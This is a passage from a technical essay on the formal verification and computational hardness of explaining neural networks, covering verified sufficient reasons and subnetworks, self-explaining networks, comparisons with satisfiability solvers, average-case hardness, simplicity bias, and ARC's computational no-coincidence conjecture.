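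The guarantees also cover only small changes in brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file are about 0.004 apart. With ε = 0.01, a free pixel can move by at most two levels. With ε = 0.001, it can't move by even one, so the region around a CIFAR-10 image contains no other image that such a file could store. Bassan and colleagues chose the smaller value because they found the CIFAR-10 network "to be not very robust".

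Even so, explanations from faster methods usually failed this modest test. Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, check sufficiency by sampling. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. The figures for SIS were 22, 6 and 0 per cent.

### Subnetworks with guarantees

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan apply verification to structural queries. They go through a network's parts one at a time, removing each one if α,β-CROWN can prove that the remaining subnetwork still behaves like the whole network. The parts are single neurons or, in image networks, filters (groups of neurons that apply the same weights at different positions).

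The paper studies two guarantees. Under input robustness, the removed parts output 0, and the subnetwork's output must stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's for every input in the region within ε of some reference images. Under patching robustness, the input is a reference image, and the output must stay within δ even when the removed parts take any values they could have on some input in that region. Patching robustness addresses a common criticism of setting removed parts to 0, that they may never output 0 in normal use.

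A verifier normally examines one network, so Hadad and colleagues join the full network and the subnetwork side by side into a single network with shared inputs. The verifier then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, they give the two halves separate inputs and set the removed parts of the subnetwork to the values those parts have in the full network.

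They compared this with a search that checks only the reference images. The table shows the results for input robustness. TaxiNet predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from camera images.

| Network | Parts | Kept by sampling | Sampled subnetworks that are robust | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
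| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |

The sampled search took less than a second on average. The robustness figures exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases where the verifier timed out.

Requiring a proof adds few parts to a subnetwork, but the comparison somewhat favours the proofs, because the sampled search tested each subnetwork on only three images and never on altered versions of them. A search that also tried random alterations might do better. Each verified subnetwork accounts only for three images and their close neighbours, which falls far short of explaining how the network recognises a digit.

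Stronger guarantees can also require subnetworks almost as large as the full network, which makes them less useful as explanations. When Hadad and colleagues raised ε for MNIST from 0.01 to 0.05, the verified subnetworks grew from about 16 to about 29 of the 31 neurons. With patching robustness, the CIFAR-10 subnetworks kept 65.6 of the 72 filters on average.

Removing parts one at a time can also stop too early, leaving parts that could be removed together. For x between 0 and 1, the network relu(x) − relu(x) + x computes x. Deleting any one of the three terms changes the output, but deleting both ReLU terms does not. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass avoids this problem if the subnetwork must satisfy both guarantees together, the patching region contains the input region, and any mixture of possible activations is also possible. The last condition is hard to meet because neurons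 that receive the same input rarely vary independently.

### Networks that name their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, avoid the search altogether by training a network to output a sufficient reason along with its prediction. Besides the class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each input feature, and the features that score at least ½ form the reason. During training, the network then processes a second input, which keeps the features in the reason and changes the others. Training minimises

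L = L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

The first term penalises wrong predictions, and L_faith penalises a change of prediction on the second input. L_card is the sum of the feature scores, which keeps reasons short. Without it, the network could include every feature in its reason. The constants λ and ξ set the relative weights of the terms.

The changed features can take a fixed value, random values, or values from an attack. The attack follows the gradient to look for changes of at most ε = 0.12 that alter the prediction. Bassan, Eliav and Gur report these results for networks trained with the attack:

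| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the input in the reason | 1.42% | 12.99% | 0.46% |
| Time per reason | about 10⁻⁶ s | about 10⁻⁵ s | about 10⁻⁴ s |
| Time per reason, Anchors | 0.11 s | 0.8 s | 118.6 s |
| Reasons that withstood the attack | 99.28% | 90.43% | 80.88% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | +0.15 | −1.96 | −4.7 |

The method produces reasons at least 10,000 times faster than Anchors, although training takes about twice as much computation as usual, and more with the attack. The hardness results don't rule out this speedup, because training produces a network for which short reasons are easy to find.

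Whether the reasons are sufficient is less certain, because Bassan, Eliav and Gur tested them with the attack and not with a verifier. An attack can fail even when some allowed change would alter the prediction. On MNIST, 97.5 per cent of the explanations from Anchors withstood the attack, but in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* a verifier confirmed only 25 per cent as sufficient, even though the allowed changes were twelve times smaller. Part of this gap may be due to the different networks, or to the verifier, which relies on bounds and can fail to confirm a sufficient set. Still, a high score against an attack is weak evidence that explanations are sufficient. Checking a reason that the network has already produced would take one verification query, whereas a greedy search needs hundreds.

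### The comparison with satisfiability solvers

Satisfiability is NP-complete, but engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs and software, with formulas that can contain millions of variables. A solver assigns a value to one variable, then derives the values this forces on others. If a = 1 and b = 0 lead to a contradiction whatever the other variables are, the solver adds the clause (NOT a) OR b to rule out that combination for the rest of the search. This works well on industrial formulas, in which setting a few variables often determines many others.

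Clause learning can fail on much smaller formulas. The claim that 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, needs only 380 variables. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that for formulas of this kind, the kind of refutation that basic clause learning produces must grow exponentially. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to a formula's difficulty, just as the number of neurons is for a network.

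Hadad and colleagues use such a solver to look for the smallest subnetwork. They call a set of parts a blocking set if no subnetwork that leaves out the whole set can satisfy the guarantees. When adding parts never breaks the guarantees, the smallest subnetwork is the smallest set that contains at least one part from every blocking set. Finding that set is NP-complete, but they note that modern solvers often do it efficiently. Finding the blocking sets takes a lot of computation because each candidate requires a verification query, and a network with 31 neurons has 4,991 sets of one, two or three neurons. They stopped at sets of three, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest subnetwork. In some runs the greedy search had already found a subnetwork of that size, so its result was provably the smallest.

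The success of satisfiability solvers shows that NP-completeness alone does not rule out useful tools, but it is weaker evidence that network verifiers will scale as far. A clause usually involves a handful of variables, so fixing one variable can force the values of several others. A neuron in a fully connected layer sums the outputs of every neuron in the previous layer, so fixing one of those as active or inactive may barely narrow the range of the sum. NeuralSAT, which adapts the search methods of satisfiability solvers to networks, settled 2,637 queries in the competition, about 500 fewer than α,β-CROWN.

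### The distance to language models

Large language models with public weights have reached about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 240,000 times as many as the largest network that Bassan and colleagues explained in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. The networks in which Hadad and colleagues found verified subnetworks all have fewer than 300,000 parameters, going by their layer sizes, so a trillion-parameter model is more than three million times as large.

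Architecture adds to the difficulty. The 2026 competition included two transformers that classify small images, with two and three layers and three attention heads per layer. α,β-CROWN's developers had kept them shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification feasible, and the networks classified only about 60 per cent of images correctly. In the competition's safeNLP benchmark, on questions put to chatbots, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier examines only the classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes those numbers as input.

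## Are trained networks easier or harder to explain than the worst case?

The hardness theorems show that, for certain queries, every efficient method fails on some networks. This implies that a method must fail on trained networks only if training produces networks of the hard kind, which none of the theorems so far shows. Their reductions construct the weights directly from a graph or a formula, without any training.

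The premise would have to be that, for a specified training procedure and source of training data, no efficient algorithm answers the query correctly on most of the resulting networks. This is an average-case hardness assumption in which the instances are networks produced by training.

### Algorithms that are almost never wrong

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved that many queries about a network's subnetworks are NP-hard. They also showed that, for these queries, no algorithm that always runs in polynomial time can give the correct output "in all but a small number of cases" unless P = NP. The "small number" here is far smaller than one network in a hundred, so the theorem is not strong evidence that explanation is hard in practice.

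The notion comes from *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012), which counts an algorithm's errors among all instances that take n bits to write down. If a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem makes at most polynomially many errors at each length, then P = NP. The existence of an algorithm that makes more errors would have weaker consequences. The last column gives the number of errors for instances of a million bits, about the size of a network with 125,000 eight-bit weights.

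| Errors allowed at length n | Consequence for an NP-hard problem | Errors at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| n³, or any other polynomial | P = NP | 10¹⁸ |
| n to the power log₂ n | Every NP problem has an algorithm only slightly slower than polynomial | about 10¹²⁰ |
| 2 to the power √n | None in general, since some NP-complete problems have such algorithms | about 10³⁰¹ |

There are about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ strings of a million bits. NP-hardness alone does not rule out an algorithm that errs on 10³⁰¹ of them, which is too small a fraction for anyone to notice. The NP-complete problems in the last row are artificial. They come from padding each instance with a long run of ones, so that hardly any string of a given length is a genuine instance.

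For functional queries about networks, polynomially few errors are impossible because an algorithm with so few errors could be turned into one with none. Take any network and add a hidden neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by 0. Changing this neuron's bias gives a different network that computes the same function. Suppose an algorithm errs on at most a million instances of each length. A 21-bit bias gives more than two million versions of the network, all of the same length. We can run the algorithm on 2,000,001 of them and take the majority answer, which must be right.

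The argument also shows that the theorem has little to do with training. An algorithm that fails on one hard network must fail on a great many copies of it, but the copies may differ only in a neuron that does nothing. Suppose people eventually train a trillion networks of this size. An algorithm could make the 10¹⁸ errors that the theorem requires and be right about every trained network, or wrong about every one. The number of errors can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on which instances people care about.

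Hemaspaandra and Williams point out that satisfiability solvers, if stopped after polynomial time, would fail on a very large share of all formulas. Yet they do well on industrial formulas, which come from a small, highly structured subset.

### A bias towards simple functions

Trained networks may be structured in a similar way. *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes experiments in which Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave untrained networks random parameters and found that they tended to compute simple Boolean functions. They argued that this is why networks generalise well, because real data tend to follow simple rules and a network that fits the data is likely to compute a simple function too.

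A perceptron shows how such a bias can arise. Suppose it has seven input bits and no bias term, and each weight is chosen at random, with equal chances of being positive or negative. All seven weights are positive with probability 1/128, in which case the perceptron outputs 1 on every input. A uniform choice among the 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) Boolean functions of seven bits would almost never give this function.

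The simplicity of a function can be measured in several ways. One common measure, Lempel–Ziv complexity, is roughly the compressed size of the function's truth table. Others are how often flipping an input bit changes the output, and how unequal the numbers of 0s and 1s in the truth table are. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work that uses these measures on Boolean data and concludes that they all indicate a bias towards simplicity. It also finds that the bias breaks down in some training settings, though these are rarely used in practice.

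The choice of activation function matters a great deal. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, calculated how similar the outputs of a very wide random network are on two different inputs. In their setting each layer changes the correlation k between the two according to a fixed rule. For ReLU, the rule works out as

C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)) / π

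Repeating this over many layers pushes the correlation towards 1, so a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output on all inputs. Subtracting 1/√(2π), about 0.4, from every ReLU makes its average output 0 for normally distributed sums. The correlation then shrinks towards 0, and the network behaves more like a random function.

| Further layers | Correlation with ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
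|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Dunbar and Aaronson prove that, among non-linear activation functions, the correlation disappears exactly when the average is 0. Tanh meets this condition, but ordinary ReLU and its smooth relative GeLU do not. These results concern networks before training. They make it plausible that training starts from simple functions and ends at simple ones, but they don't measure how hard the trained networks are to explain.

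### Simple functions with hard queries

A network that is simple in these senses is not necessarily easy to explain. Let N be the product of two different random 1,024-bit primes. A Boolean circuit of a few million gates can take two 1,024-bit numbers a and b, multiply them, and output 1 if the result is N. The network that Lemma 13 builds from this circuit outputs 1 on two of its 2²⁰⁴⁸ inputs, the two primes in either order.

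By most of the measures above, this function is extremely simple. Its truth table is almost entirely 0s, and flipping a bit almost never changes the output. Yet checking sufficient reasons for it would reveal the primes. For example, if fixing the leading bits of a to 110 doesn't guarantee the output 0, one of the primes starts with 110. About a thousand such checks recover a whole prime. A nearly constant function can be hard to explain because the explanation depends on where the rare exceptions are.

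A short description does not guarantee easy queries either. Hemaspaandra and Williams suggest that practical formulas are compressible because engineers build chips and timetables from repeated parts. They model this with formulas so regular that a small Boolean circuit can output any part on demand. But some very regular formulas, including those that encode the pigeonhole principle, are hard for solvers. An algorithm that decided the most compressible formulas in slightly more than polynomial time would imply that two much larger complexity classes are equal, which few researchers expect.

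They have more hope for a second kind of structure, which Williams, Gomes and Selman named a backdoor in 2003. A backdoor is a set of variables that, once given any values, lets a fast and simple procedure solve the rest of the formula. With a backdoor of 20 variables, there are about a million cases to try, even if the formula has a million variables. Researchers have found very small backdoors in many practical formulas, but in random 3-SAT formulas, even the smallest backdoors typically grow in proportion to the number of variables.

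The matching quantity for a ReLU network would be the number of hidden neurons that a verifier must fix as active or inactive before its bounds determine everything else. This number seems to be a better guide to a query's difficulty than the simplicity of the function. It also depends on how the network is wired, so it can differ between two networks that compute the same simple function. Hemaspaandra and Williams admit, though, that nobody has a good explanation for why practical formulas have small backdoors.

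### Easy to learn, hard to explain

One might hope that whatever an efficient algorithm can learn, another can explain. The networks built from graphs show that this is false.

Such a network computes an AND of clauses xu OR xv, one for each edge of the graph, and the minimum change at the all-zero input is the size of the smallest vertex cover. Formulas of this kind are easy to learn from examples with a method that Leslie Valiant described in 1984. The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes any clause that an example with label 1 violates. This takes little computation, since 100 variables give only 4,950 possible clauses. By a standard bound for learners that fit all their examples, about 344,000 random examples are enough to bring the error below 1 per cent with a probability of 99 per cent.

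Consider a graph with three vertices and edges 1–2 and 2–3. The learner begins with x1 OR x2, x1 OR x3, and x2 OR x3. It sees these examples:

| Example | Label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | None |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | None |
| (0, 1, 0) | 1 | Deletes x1 OR x3 |

The two remaining clauses give a network with the hidden neurons relu(1 − x1 − x2) and relu(1 − x2 − x3). On the input (0, 0, 0), flipping x2 alone is enough to change the output, because vertex 2 touches both edges.

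The same construction works for every graph. For each pair of vertices, the training set needs one example in which those two bits are 0 and all the others are 1. Its label is 0 if an edge joins the pair and 1 otherwise. The learner then learns exactly the clauses of the graph. An efficient method for explaining every network that this learner produces would therefore solve Vertex Cover efficiently, so no such method exists unless P = NP.

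For this learner, a worst-case version of the missing premise is true. For any efficient explanation method, some training sets lead to networks that the method can't explain. But the learner isn't gradient descent, and the training sets come from graphs chosen to be hard. The argument doesn't show that photographs or text lead to such networks, or that most training sets do.

A function can also be hard to learn but easy to explain. The small transformers in the experiments described earlier failed to learn parity, but explaining a network that computes parity correctly is trivial, because flipping any one bit changes the output and the only sufficient reason is the full set of input bits.

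### Problems that are hard on average

Some problems appear to be hard on most instances as well as the worst ones. The classic case is random formulas, whose clauses are drawn at random with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. Hemaspaandra and Williams report that modern solvers need exponential time on these formulas. Solvers based on clause learning provably do, because any refutation of the kind they produce must be exponentially long. Simple local search does work in polynomial time when there are few clauses per variable. It is unknown whether some quite different algorithm could efficiently decide nearly all random 3-SAT formulas, though researchers have conjectured that none can.

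Cryptography relies on the same kind of hardness. Nobody knows an efficient classical algorithm that factors even a small share of the products of two large random primes. The transfer argument still applies, so the factoring networks above are hard to explain on average if one draws N this way. A method that explained most of these networks would factor most of these numbers.

Designers can also disguise a network. Dunbar and Aaronson note that cryptographic obfuscation makes arbitrary models opaque in the worst case. Opaque networks can therefore exist, but this doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

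Training on random examples would not produce the factoring network, because every example anyone would ever draw has the label 0, so the training data look the same as for a constant function. Cryptographers build pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips without a secret key. No efficient training procedure can learn to predict such a function from examples, because accurate predictions would distinguish its outputs from coin flips. So the functions with the best evidence of being hard on average are often ones that training cannot find.

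Even when a trained network computes an ordinary function, it can be hard to explain because of the question being asked about it. Suppose that training produced a network that multiplied 1,024-bit numbers correctly. Multiplication is a known function, and there are plenty of examples to learn from. But asking which inputs would have given the output N, which is the same kind of question as asking what an applicant should change to get a loan, requires factoring N.

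### The no-coincidence conjecture

Everything so far concerns how hard it is to find an explanation. Another question is whether an explanation always exists. Eric Neyman put a version of this question to complexity theorists in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC looks for explanations of neural networks that a computer can use, even if no person can understand them.

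The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect there to be a reason. ARC treats a trained network as such a coincidence, because it does far better on its training data than a network with random weights. If Gowers is right, something about the network's structure explains why it does better.

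To make the idea precise, Neyman replaces networks with reversible Boolean circuits. These have as many output bits as input bits, and each gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so one could run the whole circuit backwards. Let C be such a circuit with 3n input bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

If C behaved like a random shuffling of its inputs, P(C) could hold only by an extremely unlikely coincidence. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such cases. The probability of having none is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. But some circuits have the property for a clear reason. For example, a circuit that negates every bit turns final zeros into ones.

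The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a string π, and for which two things hold:

- For every C with the property P(C), some string π of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no string π makes V accept.

The string π is the explanation. For the circuit that negates every bit, π could be a list of the NOT gates on the last n bits. Neyman suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates, each acting on three bits, with the wiring and the gates chosen at random. For n = 10, the circuit has a thousand gates.

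With 100 per cent instead of 99, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most researchers reject. P(C) is hard to confirm because it can encode the unsatisfiability of an ordinary Boolean circuit. Given such a circuit D with n inputs, one can build a reversible circuit C that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and negates z unless D(x) = 1. An input that ends in n zeros keeps them exactly when D(x) = 1, so P(C) holds exactly when D is unsatisfiable. (The post has "satisfiable" here, evidently a slip.) As with sufficient reasons, short proofs of such claims probably do not always exist.

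The 1 per cent allowance lets V accept something weaker than a proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n without any pattern. Changing the first n bits doesn't affect whether the output ends in zeros, so there are effectively only 2ⁿ chances for a match, each with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The chance of no match is about 1/e, or 37 per cent. Since V must accept every circuit for which P is true, it should accept "the first n bits are unchanged" as an explanation, even though P is false for most circuits of this kind.

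Neyman chose reversible circuits after two simpler versions failed. The first version used circuits with one output bit that always output 1. But many natural ways of drawing random circuits mostly produce constant functions, much as deep random ReLU networks do, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is unsurprising. A verifier could also try some random inputs and ignore π. The second version used circuits with 2n inputs and n outputs that never output all zeros. Sampling cannot determine whether a circuit has this property, but the circuits were still too likely to be constant. Random reversible circuits avoid both problems, as far as ARC knows.

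Even if the conjecture is true, it does not provide a way to find π. Finding a proof can be much harder than checking it. For example, the two prime factors of N are a short, easily checked proof that N is not prime, but finding them may be infeasible. A proof of the conjecture would therefore leave all the hardness results in place.

### Objections and later work

The simplest way to refute the conjecture would be to exhibit a circuit that has the property for no reason, but showing that it has the property seems to require a proof, which would itself be an explanation. Neyman replied to a point of this sort that a refutation could instead show indirectly that every verifier misses some circuit with the property, without exhibiting one. He also reported that in ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits, the reason was immediately obvious whenever a circuit had the property. This is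 weak evidence about large circuits, because small ones have little room for a reason that is hard to find.

ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out circuits that have the property by chance, which may be impossible even though nobody expects to find one. Neyman also concedes that the conjecture could be true or false for uninteresting reasons, such as a clever verifier based on sampling. He thinks an uninteresting proof is more likely than an uninteresting disproof.

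The phrase "99 per cent of random reversible circuits" is another difficulty. A follow-up from March 2025, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, restricts the phrase to circuits for which P is false, and shows that with a plausible extra assumption the conjecture then implies much stronger versions of itself. Jacob Hilton answered that the two wordings are equivalent if hardly any random circuits satisfy P, which he considers very likely. If many did, P would be no coincidence, and he thinks ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. Dunbar and Aaronson conclude that P is rare from a 2025 proof by Gay and colleagues that the outputs of a random reversible circuit are nearly independent.

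They also propose a version for neural networks, which is why they studied how correlations change from layer to layer. In this version, the coincidence is that no input in a large set makes all of the network's outputs negative. This is surprising only if the outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, so they recommend zero-mean activation functions such as tanh or the shifted ReLU. Their networks are very different from trained ones, because the weights are random and the calculation requires width to grow exponentially with depth.

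The conjecture requires an explanation for every circuit with the property, so a few strange circuits for each verifier would refute it. Those circuits could be as rare as the hard instances in any other worst-case theorem. Dunbar and Aaronson therefore go too far when they say that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and we should expect them inside AI models. A proof of the conjecture wouldn't settle whether trained networks can be explained either, because the conjecture is about circuits with a surprising pattern of zeros, while the surprising property of a trained network is its low error on data.

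ARC has since moved to a goal that is easier to test. *Low probability estimation* describes ARC's "matching sampling principle", the conjecture that analysing a network's structure can give estimates at least as good as those from running it on random inputs. ARC is working on this for networks with random weights. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* describes the current aim as predicting a network's outputs with certifiably at least the accuracy of sampling. Unlike ARC's earlier conjecture, this requires an algorithm that produces the answer. A success would therefore show that one can compute something useful from a network's structure, and a failure on a specific family of networks would also be informative.
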